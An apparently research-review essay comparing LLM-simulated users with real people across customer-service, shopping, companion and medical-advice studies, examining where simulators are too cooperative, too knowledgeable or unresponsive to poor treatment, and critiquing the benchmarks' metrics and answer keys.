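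Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured how much an agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 τ-bench retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o, 71.3 per cent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could report an improvement of nearly nine points by changing only the simulated customer. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference may arise because the newer models' training data included τ-bench.

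They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and gave each participant four retail tasks. They had picked 18 tasks by running GPT-4o as both customer and agent five times on each, and taking three tasks from every level of success: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. The simulated average was therefore 50 per cent. American participants averaged 45.2 per cent, which looks like a close match. But on the tasks that GPT-4o always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of the Americans, and on the tasks at the 60 per cent level it succeeded with only 39.0 per cent. These errors mostly cancel in the average, so the researchers added up their sizes instead:

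E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The result for Americans was 15.1 percentage points. Comparing two groups of people would also show a gap. In the Carnegie Mellon study, which used different tasks and a different agent, a gap of this kind was 8.1 points.

The underestimate on the hardest tasks is partly built into the method. Success rates can't fall below 0 per cent, so any success with people at that level counts as an underestimate, just as any failure with people at the 100 per cent level counts as an overestimate. With only five runs per task, the agent may also fail all five through bad luck, and the task would then look easier on another five runs even with the same simulator. The gap at the 60 per cent level is better evidence because the success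 rate with people could have been higher or lower, although it comes from only three tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the agents' lower success with people is due to initiative. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
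|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

People misunderstood the instructions or followed only part of them. A paid participant may, for example, overlook one of several conditions in a description of what to ask for. Real customers forget things too, but they already know what they want. Some of the difficulty that people add to τ-bench therefore probably comes from having to learn a goal from written instructions, which an agent's real customers don't have to do.

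### Speakers of different kinds of English

The simulated success rate is a single figure for all customers, so it can be accurate for one group and badly wrong for another. Using participants' self-reports, Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who mostly use Standard American English (SAE) with Black Americans who mostly use African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of the first group and 39.4 per cent of the second, a difference that remained significant after accounting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the difference was about 19 points, though this rests on only 22 AAVE speakers. The gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers.

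With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right action but got the details wrong (39.0 against 25.2 per cent of tasks). This suggests misunderstandings about details such as the item or payment method. The study cannot show whether dialect caused them, because race and dialect varied together and the researchers do not report how strongly participants' typed messages differed in dialect.

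Differences between countries were smaller and not significant. Among people aged 18 to 34, success ranged from 41.0 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English to 49.2 per cent for speakers of Standard American English, with India, Kenya and Nigeria in between.

### Are simulated customers passive?

Simulated customers were less passive than people by two measures. In *Lost in Simulation*, they asked a question in 18.8 per cent of their messages, compared with 9.8 per cent for people. Every human group asked questions less often than the simulated customers, with rates from 4.3 per cent in Nigeria to 14.5 per cent among young speakers of Standard American English. The simulated and human conversations were about equally long. In the Carnegie Mellon study, GPT-4o suggested a different approach in 19.1 per cent of its messages and CoSER-8B, a model trained for role-play, did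 so in 16.5 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for people.

Neither count measures initiative cleanly. τ-bench's instructions already contain many of the customer's questions, as in the task with the $1,131 card. A simulator that carefully works through them will ask more questions than a person who skips some, without showing any initiative of its own. Simulated customers also used polite expressions about twice as often as people did (in 39.2 per cent of messages, against 19.9 per cent), and polite requests are often phrased as questions.

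The count of changed approaches has a worse problem, because its patterns include the word "instead", which can also appear in an original request. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues print, a person's original request is to swap a luggage set for the same one "in red instead". Whether simulated customers change approach more or less often than people also depends on the model. On the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini changed its approach in 8 per cent of messages and people in 12 per cent.

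Simulated users' responses to advice provide better evidence of passivity. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, presents and courses of study with an AI assistant. This task differs from customer service because the users chose a plan for themselves and had no database to change, but it gives them more room to lead.

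| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tokens per user message | 37 | 178 |
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Gave no feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

Simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing presents, and then typically thanked the assistant and said they would follow it. People more often built a plan step by step. Only 3.3 per cent of their conversations contained any negative feedback, and most people moved on to the next thing they wanted to know. The main difference is therefore that people don't treat the assistant's suggestions as something that needs an answer, and a developer wouldn't correct this by making simulated users complain.

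People talked to several assistants, including Claude and Gemini models, while simulated users talked only to GPT models, whose replies were much shorter. The two groups also had different mixes of tasks. But the gap between 14 and 96 per cent is too large for these differences alone to explain.

Across the studies, simulated customers are active in cooperative ways. They ask questions, add details, express doubts about their own requests and, with some models, offer alternatives when the agent gets stuck. They do these things at least as often as people do, but they too rarely refuse bluntly, give bare answers or leave the agent's suggestions unanswered. A simulated customer can therefore take the initiative for much of a conversation and still be easy to deal with, because its actions usually bring the task closer to completion.

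### Asking for a more human customer

Developers can try to correct this by describing real customers to the simulator. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and gave it to GPT-5-mini for 25 airline and 25 retail tasks. They instructed the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after mistakes.

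| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages with dashes | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite and gave less information up front, as intended. But it also became twice as uncertain as people, though its uncertainty had been about right before, and it used fewer emotional words even though it had been told to show frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, mostly because of lower scores for reaction to errors and for outcomes. The gap between the agent's success with simulated and human customers grew from 18 to 29 points.

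The researchers acknowledge that testing one prompt on one small model provides little evidence against prompting. The score for reaction to errors is also fragile, because it depends on words that appear in about one message in a hundred. The result does show that a list of human traits is a poor set of instructions. People in the study expressed uncertainty when they were unsure of something, but the prompt asked GPT-5-mini for uncertainty in general, without specifying how much people show or when.

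Seshadri and colleagues tried a smaller change, telling GPT-4o to use polite expressions at most once or twice in a conversation. The gap between simulated and human results shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Some would probably have moved in a rerun without the change, but the researchers do not report one. They also gave the simulated customer a typical name and a home city. This narrowed the gap by 7.9 points for India, left it about the same for Nigeria and widened it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

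### Customers who have their own reasons

The people in these studies were also following instructions. Seshadri and colleagues told participants that they wanted to complete all the requests in the task, and gave them their opening line. The Carnegie Mellon researchers kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had followed the task with reasonable effort. In a trial of this check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including six that a researcher had accepted. Participants who lost patience and left may therefore be missing from the human results. Studies using τ-bench can show how people pursue an assigned goal, but not whether they would have kept it.

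Chen studied customers deciding whether to spend their own money, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service on behalf of their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them. At several points in each of 374 conversations, Chen gave a Claude model the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and asked it to write the parent's next message. In a separate call, a language model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

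Among parents who never paid, 25.1 per cent of the real messages resisted the agent, compared with 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. The simulated parents were considering the purchase in 40.1 per cent of messages, compared with 21.9 per cent for the real parents. When one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" The difference was largest after a sales pitch, so an agent trained on simulated customers like these could learn that pitching works better than it does.

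Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. Its average error for non-buyers fell from 0.40 of a step on the scale to 0.10. The error for buyers went from 0.09 to −0.19, so simulated buyers were now too reluctant. The difference between the two groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

This conclusion sets too high a standard for the simulator, which has no information about who will eventually pay. A real message such as "No need" is evidence that the parent won't pay. Even a simulator that produced each reply exactly as often as real parents do at that point would seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers, so some of the difference between the groups is unavoidable. The average error across all parents is a fairer test. With buyers and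 non-buyers weighted by their real proportions, it fell from about 0.31 of a step to about 0.02. On this measure the instruction worked, at least for the average amount of resistance.

The paper's title is also broader than its method supports. Chen compared messages only at points where the real parent had written one, so the experiment does not measure how often simulated parents would have stopped replying. It does show that an ordinary prompted simulator underestimates how often people with a real choice say no, and that researchers can find this out without using role-players with assigned goals.

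### Faults in τ-bench's scoring

The success rates in both τ-bench studies depend on answer keys that are often wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a university leaderboard for AI agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves those tasks out, some keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. *SABER* (2025) found retail tasks that tell the customer to pay with "the credit card" when several are on file. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since made many corrections to the original tasks.

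Faulty tasks affect both human and simulated customers, so they matter less for the comparison than for the absolute figures, but their effects do not cancel completely. A person who sees two credit cards may ask which one to use or pick one, while a simulator may do something else, and only one choice matches the answer key.

The participants' judgements also differed widely from the scores. Participants said that 70.6 per cent of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures were successful, and that 33 per cent of those it marked as passes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some had presumably accepted a solution that the designers hadn't planned for, which a real customer is free to do. Others may not have known that the agent had entered something wrong in a database they couldn't see.

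The scoring is least informative when a customer leaves the chat early. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks, because the correct outcome for those tasks is an unchanged database. If a customer closed the chat in anger after one message, the agent would pass those tasks but fail the others even if it had done nothing wrong.

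## Simulated shoppers: the next action, frustration and leaving

In τ-bench, people and models both work from a written goal, whereas online shops have records of customers who came with their own goals. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, containing 230,965 actions by 3,526 users who had agreed to data collection. About 14 per cent of the sessions (4,432) ended in a purchase, and the rest ended with the shopper closing the window.

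### Predicting the next action

Each session starts with a search. After that, the shopper can click on something, type and submit text, or close the window. The model sees a simplified text version of the current page, along with the earlier pages and actions, and predicts what the shopper did next. It writes a reason first and then the action:

f(c₁…ₜ, a₁…ₜ₋₁, r₁…ₜ₋₁) = rₜ, aₜ

where c stands for the pages, a for the actions and r for the reasons. Nobody had recorded the shoppers' reasons, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented plausible ones from the pages and actions. At every step the model receives the shopper's real actions up to that point, so an early mistake does not carry over.

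A prediction counts as correct only if it exactly matches the type of action, its target and any typed text. The last column of the table shows how well the models predicted whether a session would end in a purchase.

| | Next action correct | Purchase predicted (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.86% | 20.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.25% | 11.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions | 16.67% | 26.92% |
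| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and reasons | 17.26% | 33.86% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the prompted models, but its purchase score is worse than it looks, because a model that predicted a purchase every time would score about 24 per cent if the test sessions had the same share of purchases as the whole dataset.

The prompted models tended to buy something or carry on where real shoppers closed the window. They also overused filters and rarely revised a search. People searched 2.82 times per session on average, over seven times as often as they applied a filter. One shopper searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling. The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the correction, while Claude clicked on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect that prompted models buy too much because developers train and test them on completing tasks. Fine-tuned models had a mix of actions closer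 to people's and predicted more accurately when shoppers would leave.

Exact matching is a harsh measure because a shopper could reasonably do several things next. Suppose that, after a disappointing page of results, 40 per cent of shoppers would search again, 25 per cent would open the first product, 20 per cent would open the second and 15 per cent would leave. The best possible score is 40 per cent, which a model gets by always predicting another search. A simulator that chose each action exactly as often as shoppers do would be right only

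0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 28.5 per cent

of the time. The measure therefore prefers a model that never leaves to a perfect simulation of the group. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that even the same person might not repeat a typo or a half-random click. They suggest giving credit for equivalent actions or comparing the overall mix of actions. People also saw product photos that the models did not.

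So a score of 11.86 per cent does not mean that the models got the other 88 per cent of human behaviour wrong. Scores also vary between datasets. On OPeRA, a smaller collection of sessions from 51 shoppers, GPT-4.1 reached 21.28 per cent with prompting and a fine-tuned Qwen model reached 35.14 per cent. *Customer-R1* (2025) reports an increase from 7.32 per cent with prompting to 39.58 per cent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The benefit of training is more consistent across these experiments than the scores themselves.

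### Three months on one platform

The reason for a purchase may lie outside the session. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniBehavior, a benchmark that covers three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, across videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping and search.

The researchers traced 180 purchases and similar events back through these records. In 81.8 per cent of cases the chain of related actions crossed several settings, and in over 60 per cent it included an action from more than three days earlier. One user searched for the brand Xiaomi and bought a product 12 days later, after several related videos and a live stream. A language model picked out these chains and people checked them. But anyone who looks through thousands of actions will probably find some that relate to a purchase, so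 the chains are plausible but unproven explanations.

A second experiment gives better evidence that a person's history matters. When Qwen3-235B predicted yes-or-no actions, such as whether a user would like a video, its F1 score was 0.26 with the user's own history and 0.12 with either no history or another user's.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 11 models, scored 44.55 out of 100 overall. Three people who predicted a sample of the same users' actions averaged 56.11, so these users were hard for people to predict too. Giving the models longer records, up to 128,000 tokens, did not reliably improve their scores.

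Real users responded positively, for example by liking or buying something, less than 10 per cent of the time, and simulators such as Gemini 3 Flash overestimated their engagement by 40 to 60 per cent. Simulated users were also too similar to each other. Chen and colleagues divided the typical variation within one user's behaviour by the typical difference between users, and got about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so two simulated users differed from each other only slightly more than one simulated user varied from one occasion to another.

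Both benchmarks compare models with what people did in the shop as it was, so they cannot show what the same people would have done if the shop had treated them worse.

### A good recommender and a poor one

In *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google paid 897 people to look for clothes and shoes with an AI recommender, as if shopping for themselves. Participants could stop at any time for any reason. Without telling them, the researchers randomly assigned about 80 per cent of the shopping tasks to a good recommender and 20 per cent to a deliberately poor one. The study produced 4,146 conversations.

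The poor recommender had a weakened search engine and instructions to misread keywords slightly, ask tangential questions and add irrelevant facts. When a customer wanted black heels for a wedding, it asked whether they planned to dance the night away and claimed that brides in some cultures wear black shoes.

After each conversation, the participants reviewed it and reported how they had felt at each turn. Reported frustration rose from 6 per cent with the good recommender to 16 per cent with the poor one, while satisfaction fell from 38 to 23 per cent. Their behaviour changed less. Most conversations lasted no more than three turns anyway, and those with the poor recommender were only slightly shorter. The share of people who accepted a recommendation fell by 10.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

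The researchers built three simulated shoppers from Gemini models. They prompted the first with written instructions, including permission to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar real conversations as examples at every turn. They fine-tuned the third on the participants' messages.

Their first test, on population statistics, compares simulated and real conversations on 11 measures, such as the number of turns and how often the shopper rejects a recommendation. The distance on each measure is

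D = max |F_H(x) − F_S(x)|

where F_H(x) and F_S(x) are the shares of human and simulated conversations with a value of x or less. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The fine-tuned simulator and the one with examples were closer to people than the prompted one on most measures.

For the second test, human-likeness, the researchers trained a model to tell real conversations from simulated ones. It was right 99 per cent of the time, and on average gave simulated conversations a 0.4 per cent chance of being real. A much simpler program that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92 per cent of the time. Wording alone is therefore enough to identify these simulators, so a low score on this test is weak evidence of whether their decisions are realistic.

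The third test, counterfactual validation, examines how a simulator behaves with an assistant unlike any in its data. The researchers fitted two of the simulators only to conversations with the good recommender and then had them talk to the poor one. The table gives the two simulators' distances from the people who used the poor recommender. For comparison, the last column gives the distance between two groups of people who used the good recommender.

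| | Prompted | With examples | Fine-tuned | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.033 |
| Words written by the shopper | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.045 |
| Stating a preference | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.017 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.029 |

The fitted simulators became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a shorter account for Google also titled *ConvApparel*, write that the prompted simulator mostly stayed polite and patient. The simulators matched people least well on the number of turns, so even the fitted ones did not leave when people did.

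The evidence on frustration is weaker because a language model judged frustration from the text. The model's ratings correlated only weakly with what participants said they had felt (Kendall's tau of 0.168, where 1 is perfect agreement), and outside human raters did no better. The model also exaggerated the difference between the two recommenders.

With the poor recommender, the fine-tuned simulator that had never seen such conversations was closer to people than the version trained on conversations with both recommenders. It did better on eight of the 11 measures, including the number of turns (0.436 against 0.673). This is hard to explain, because real examples of people's reactions should have helped. Some of these differences may therefore be due to chance in training.

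### Matching the average without reacting

A simulator can reproduce the average session and still not react to bad treatment. Suppose that people accept 70 per cent of recommendations from a good recommender and 60 per cent from a poor one. If 80 per cent of the conversations are with the good recommender, and each conversation has the same number of recommendations, the overall acceptance rate is 68 per cent. A simulator that accepts 68 per cent of recommendations from either one matches that rate without reacting to the recommender's quality.

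Comparing the two groups separately helps, but this simulator would be only 2 points off with the good recommender and 8 points off with the poor one. A more direct measure compares the changes:

reaction error = (S_poor − S_good) − (H_poor − H_good)

where S and H are the simulated and human rates. Here it is 0 − (−10), or 10 points, which is the whole human reaction. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs this figure most, because an error that is the same for both versions cancels out in the comparison. The distances in *ConvApparel* cannot provide it, since each one compares simulated and real shoppers under a single recommender.

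Chen's sales conversations show the difference between the two kinds of error. The simulator was accurate after a neutral question from the sales agent, when 3.5 per cent of real parents' replies and 4.7 per cent of simulated ones showed that they were considering the purchase. After a sales pitch, it overstated their interest, and the figures were 45.3 per cent for real parents and 75.2 per cent for simulated ones.

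Getting a simulated user to leave at the right moment is harder than getting it to leave more often. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 735 real chatbot conversations, each eight turns long, in which the user had given up. After each turn, each model predicted whether the user would leave. GPT 5.4 picked the right turn in 3.9 per cent of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7 per cent. Choosing one of the eight turns at random would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time, though the models were not told that every conversation had eight turns.

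The researchers then tried to make a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, behave more like a user by changing its internal activity. They had it reflect on the same conversations first as the user and then as the assistant, and calculated the average difference in its activity. When they added this difference during prediction, the model expected the user to leave in 67 per cent of conversations, up from 48 per cent. But it picked the right turn at most 5.9 per cent of the time. Some of the error may come from the logs, because a user who stopped after turn eight may have lost patience at turn five.

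### Why labels from old conversations mislead

A developer might try to make a simulator react realistically by labelling old conversations, for instance as "frustrated user" or "successful purchase", and training it to act out the labels. *Controllable User Simulation* explains why this fails. Suppose shoppers buy one item 80 per cent of the time when an assistant recommends it, and another item 20 per cent of the time. If the old assistant recommended each item equally often, half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator given labels in the same proportions will still buy half the time when a new assistant always recommends the first item, although real shoppers would buy 80 per cent of the time. Likewise, a simulator labelled "frustrated" will be angry even with an excellent assistant, because the label partly reflects how bad the old one was.

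The paper's solution is to keep constant only what was true of the user before the conversation, such as having little patience, and to update the user's mood after every turn. This is similar to the process ρ, except that ρ changes a person's goal rather than their mood. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a related design, in which the simulator writes an assessment of the assistant's last answer before writing the user's next message.

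### Disclosure that the assistant has to earn

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets explicit rules for when simulated users reveal more to an AI companion, a system that offers emotional support. They do so only if the companion treats them well. Without this rule, a companion could get a high score just by asking a lot of questions. The simulated user is always in one of five states.

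| State | What the companion has done | What the user may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Opening | Nothing yet | Surface facts |
| 1. Asked or natural | Asked a relevant open question, or let the topic come up | Surface facts |
| 2. Felt heard | Described the user's feeling accurately, without judging or rushing to advise | Feelings |
| 3. Felt safe | Kept this up for at least two exchanges | Feelings |
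| 4. Earned deep trust | Responded well to a feeling, without avoiding it or lecturing | Deepest fears |

One simulated user is a woman who complains in her first message that her parents keep pressing her to meet possible husbands. Once she feels heard, she may admit that she does want a partner. Once she feels safe, she may also admit that she is not over a man who left her. She would need deep trust to mention her fear that nobody will ever want her, and she may never do so. If the companion argues that her parents mean well, she moves back a state and jokes to hide her wish for a partner.

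The companion must move the user through states 2 and 3 to reach deep trust, which is state 4. A lecture moves the user back one state, but a bland reply moves a user in any of the top three states back to state 1. The researchers wanted to stop a companion from keeping someone's trust with empty replies. They admit that the rule works badly in the lower states, and a bland reply in state 1 carries no penalty.

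The researchers designed the states from psychological theories of how relationships deepen, then fine-tuned the model to follow them. Real conversations were poor training data because raters judged the companion good in only 2.28 per cent of them. So the researchers generated conversations in which the same simulated user met companions that behaved well, badly or inconsistently. A separate program tracked the state and limited what the simulated user could reveal.

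The researchers compared how often simulated users revealed feelings to a good companion and to one that touched on their sore points. The difference was 0.61 for a model trained only on generated conversations and 0.08 for one trained only on real ones, where 0 means the companion's behaviour had no effect. Adding real conversations to the generated ones did not detectably improve the result. The simulator's reaction to bad treatment therefore comes almost entirely from the researchers' rules.

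The rules affected the results of *CompanionBench* (2026), a test that uses this kind of simulator. The researchers removed the information about which disclosures belong to which state from the training data, retrained the simulator and used it to rank 12 companions. Companions moved by up to three places, compared with one place when the researchers repeated the original test, but their scores did not detectably change. When a prompted GPT-5.1 played the user instead, companions moved by at most two places, but every companion's score rose, by 0.521 points. A developer who checked only the ranking would not notice that the test had become easier.

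The simulator that Liu and colleagues released reproduces the benchmark's published ranking almost exactly (correlation 0.993). But that ranking came from an earlier simulator with the same kind of rules, so the agreement does not show that real users would rank the companions the same way.

Conversations with real people only partly support the rules. People revealed deep material more often after the companion had met the conditions for it. But when the researchers had the two sides of each conversation rated separately, the companion's progress through the states did not reliably predict how much the person eventually revealed. The researchers also note that people can be less inhibited with an AI than with another person. Some real users would therefore use their first message to bring up the man who left them, which the rules do not allow.

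## Members of the public and simulated patients asking for medical advice

Someone who asks an assistant about a headache may leave out the most important symptom, either because they prefer not to mention it or because they don't know it matters. The assistant receives the same incomplete message in both cases. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave people and simulated patients the same medical scenarios and AI models to consult.

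### Ten scenarios

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario included irrelevant details of the person's lifestyle and medical history. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK which health service they needed in each scenario, with five options from self-care to an ambulance. They also asked which medical conditions the participants had considered, and counted an answer as correct if it included at least one condition from a list drawn up by four other doctors.

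The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models. Finally, they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, prompted to play a patient who consults one of the three models and then answers the questions.

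The control group's figures in the table come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the study. The figures for people using the models are upper limits that cover all three groups.

| | Models alone | Simulated patients using the models | People using the models | People without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,800 | 300 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% | 47% |
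| Chose the right service | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

People who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who didn't, and no better at choosing a service. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The simulated patients only partly reproduced the drop in scores seen with people. Their score for naming conditions was 34 points below that of the models alone, a little over half the drop with people. Their score for choosing a service did not drop.

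### Where the right answer got lost

In conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition 65.7 to 73.2 per cent of the time, averaging about 69 per cent. That is 26 points lower than when the models had the full scenario. The accuracy of people's final answers was at least another 34 points lower, so more was lost after the models made their suggestions than before. This comparison is approximate, because people could think of a condition themselves, and some may never have asked for a diagnosis.

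On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. This is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random, so people could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these people added symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. The other nine didn't, and the model gave its advice without finding out what was missing.

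People led the conversation in various ways. Several mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Under Whittaker and Stenton's rules, such a question usually gives the speaker control, but here it also narrowed what the model was likely to discuss. One person apparently withheld information on purpose to check the model's suggestions against it later. Others noticed the model's mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

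The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In two conversations, the model wrote mostly about a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia".

Readers can disagree about what happened in a transcript. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed twelve of the study's conversations for the skills expected of a doctor. When a model failed to respond, one rater interpreted it as a technical problem and the other as "hostile" behaviour.

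### How well the simulated patients predicted the results

A simulator that does too well on average could still be useful if it found the same scenarios hard as people do. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each of the three models:

h = a + b·s

where s is the simulated patients' success rate on a scenario and h is the human one. If b is 0, the simulated result says nothing about the human result. For choosing a service, b was 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, it was −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

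The values for choosing a service are weaker evidence against the simulated patients than they seem. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. If a simulated patient always makes the choice that most people make, it will score 100 per cent on a scenario that 70 per cent of people get right, and 0 per cent on one that 30 per cent get right. The slope between these two scenarios is (70 − 30) / (100 − 0), or 0.4, even though the simulator has correctly identified the harder one. Such a simulator would still hide the 30 per cent of people who choose wrongly in the easier scenario, and in medicine a developer needs to know about them.

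With only ten scenarios per model, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.58, and the other two intervals include zero. There is no sign that the simulated patients predicted how well people named conditions. The models' scores on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions were also largely unrelated to how people did.

### Lacking knowledge and lacking initiative

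The same behaviour in a medical conversation can come from a lack of knowledge or a lack of initiative. The table uses an invented patient with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck, which together can indicate bleeding around the brain.

| What the patient does | Lack of knowledge | Lack of initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the stiff neck | Thinks it has nothing to do with the headache | Suspects a connection but waits for the assistant to ask |
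| Settles on stress when the assistant suggests stress or a bleed | Can't tell which is more likely | Worries about a bleed but doesn't ask about it |
| Accepts advice to lie down | Sees nothing wrong with it | Doubts it but doesn't object |

An experiment could distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of initiative by telling half the participants which symptoms matter and leaving the assistant unchanged. Those participants had lacked knowledge if they then mention the stiff neck, and lack initiative if they still wait to be asked.

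Bean and colleagues did not run this experiment, but their results suggest that participants struggled mainly because they lacked medical knowledge. Participants had every symptom in writing in front of them, and many took an active part in the conversation. They did worst at choosing between the model's suggestions, which requires medical judgement. Initiative may even have hurt some of them, since a patient who takes the lead by asking about stress can steer the model away from the right diagnosis. Still, a lack of initiative probably contributed, since a person who couldn't decide between two suggestions could have asked the model which was more likely.

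The simulated patients may have had too much medical knowledge. The researchers told GPT-4o that it had none, but an instruction cannot remove what a model has learned, and GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. It could therefore pick out the important symptoms and recognise a good suggestion without being assertive. The instruction did have some effect, because simulated patients were much worse than GPT-4o alone at naming conditions. But if knowledge explains most of the remaining difference from people, making simulated patients interrupt and argue more will not bring their results closer to human ones. The Oxford study is strong evidence that simulated patients do not accurately predict how people fare, but much weaker evidence of an agency gap.

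### What people do when the assistant asks

An assistant can make up for either problem by asking questions, as a doctor does, but ordinary assistants seldom do so at the start. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two assistants from Google. The first reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ordinary assistant, contained no question in 90.1 per cent of the conversations that participants shared. The other assistant, which the researchers trained to ask about the user's situation, almost always asked something.

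People often answered the second assistant's questions, and their conversations about symptoms averaged 4.96 turns, compared with 3.29 for Gemini. With Gemini, they more often asked for further detail, changed topic or stopped sooner. The second assistant's layout, which put questions and answers in separate columns, may have contributed to the difference. In an earlier round, when the questions were scattered through long answers, only one participant in ten answered them directly. Another said they were "just questions for me to ask myself".

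How proactive users appear depends partly on the assistant. If an assistant rarely asks questions, its logs contain few examples of how people answer, which limits what a simulator trained on them can learn.

### Real illness

One objection to the Oxford study is that nobody in it was ill. Participants learned their symptoms from a text, much as the people who played τ-bench customers learned their goals. A real patient can feel the stiff neck and may be frightened enough to press for an answer. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out urgency and stress, and they chose written scenarios partly to avoid putting anyone at risk.

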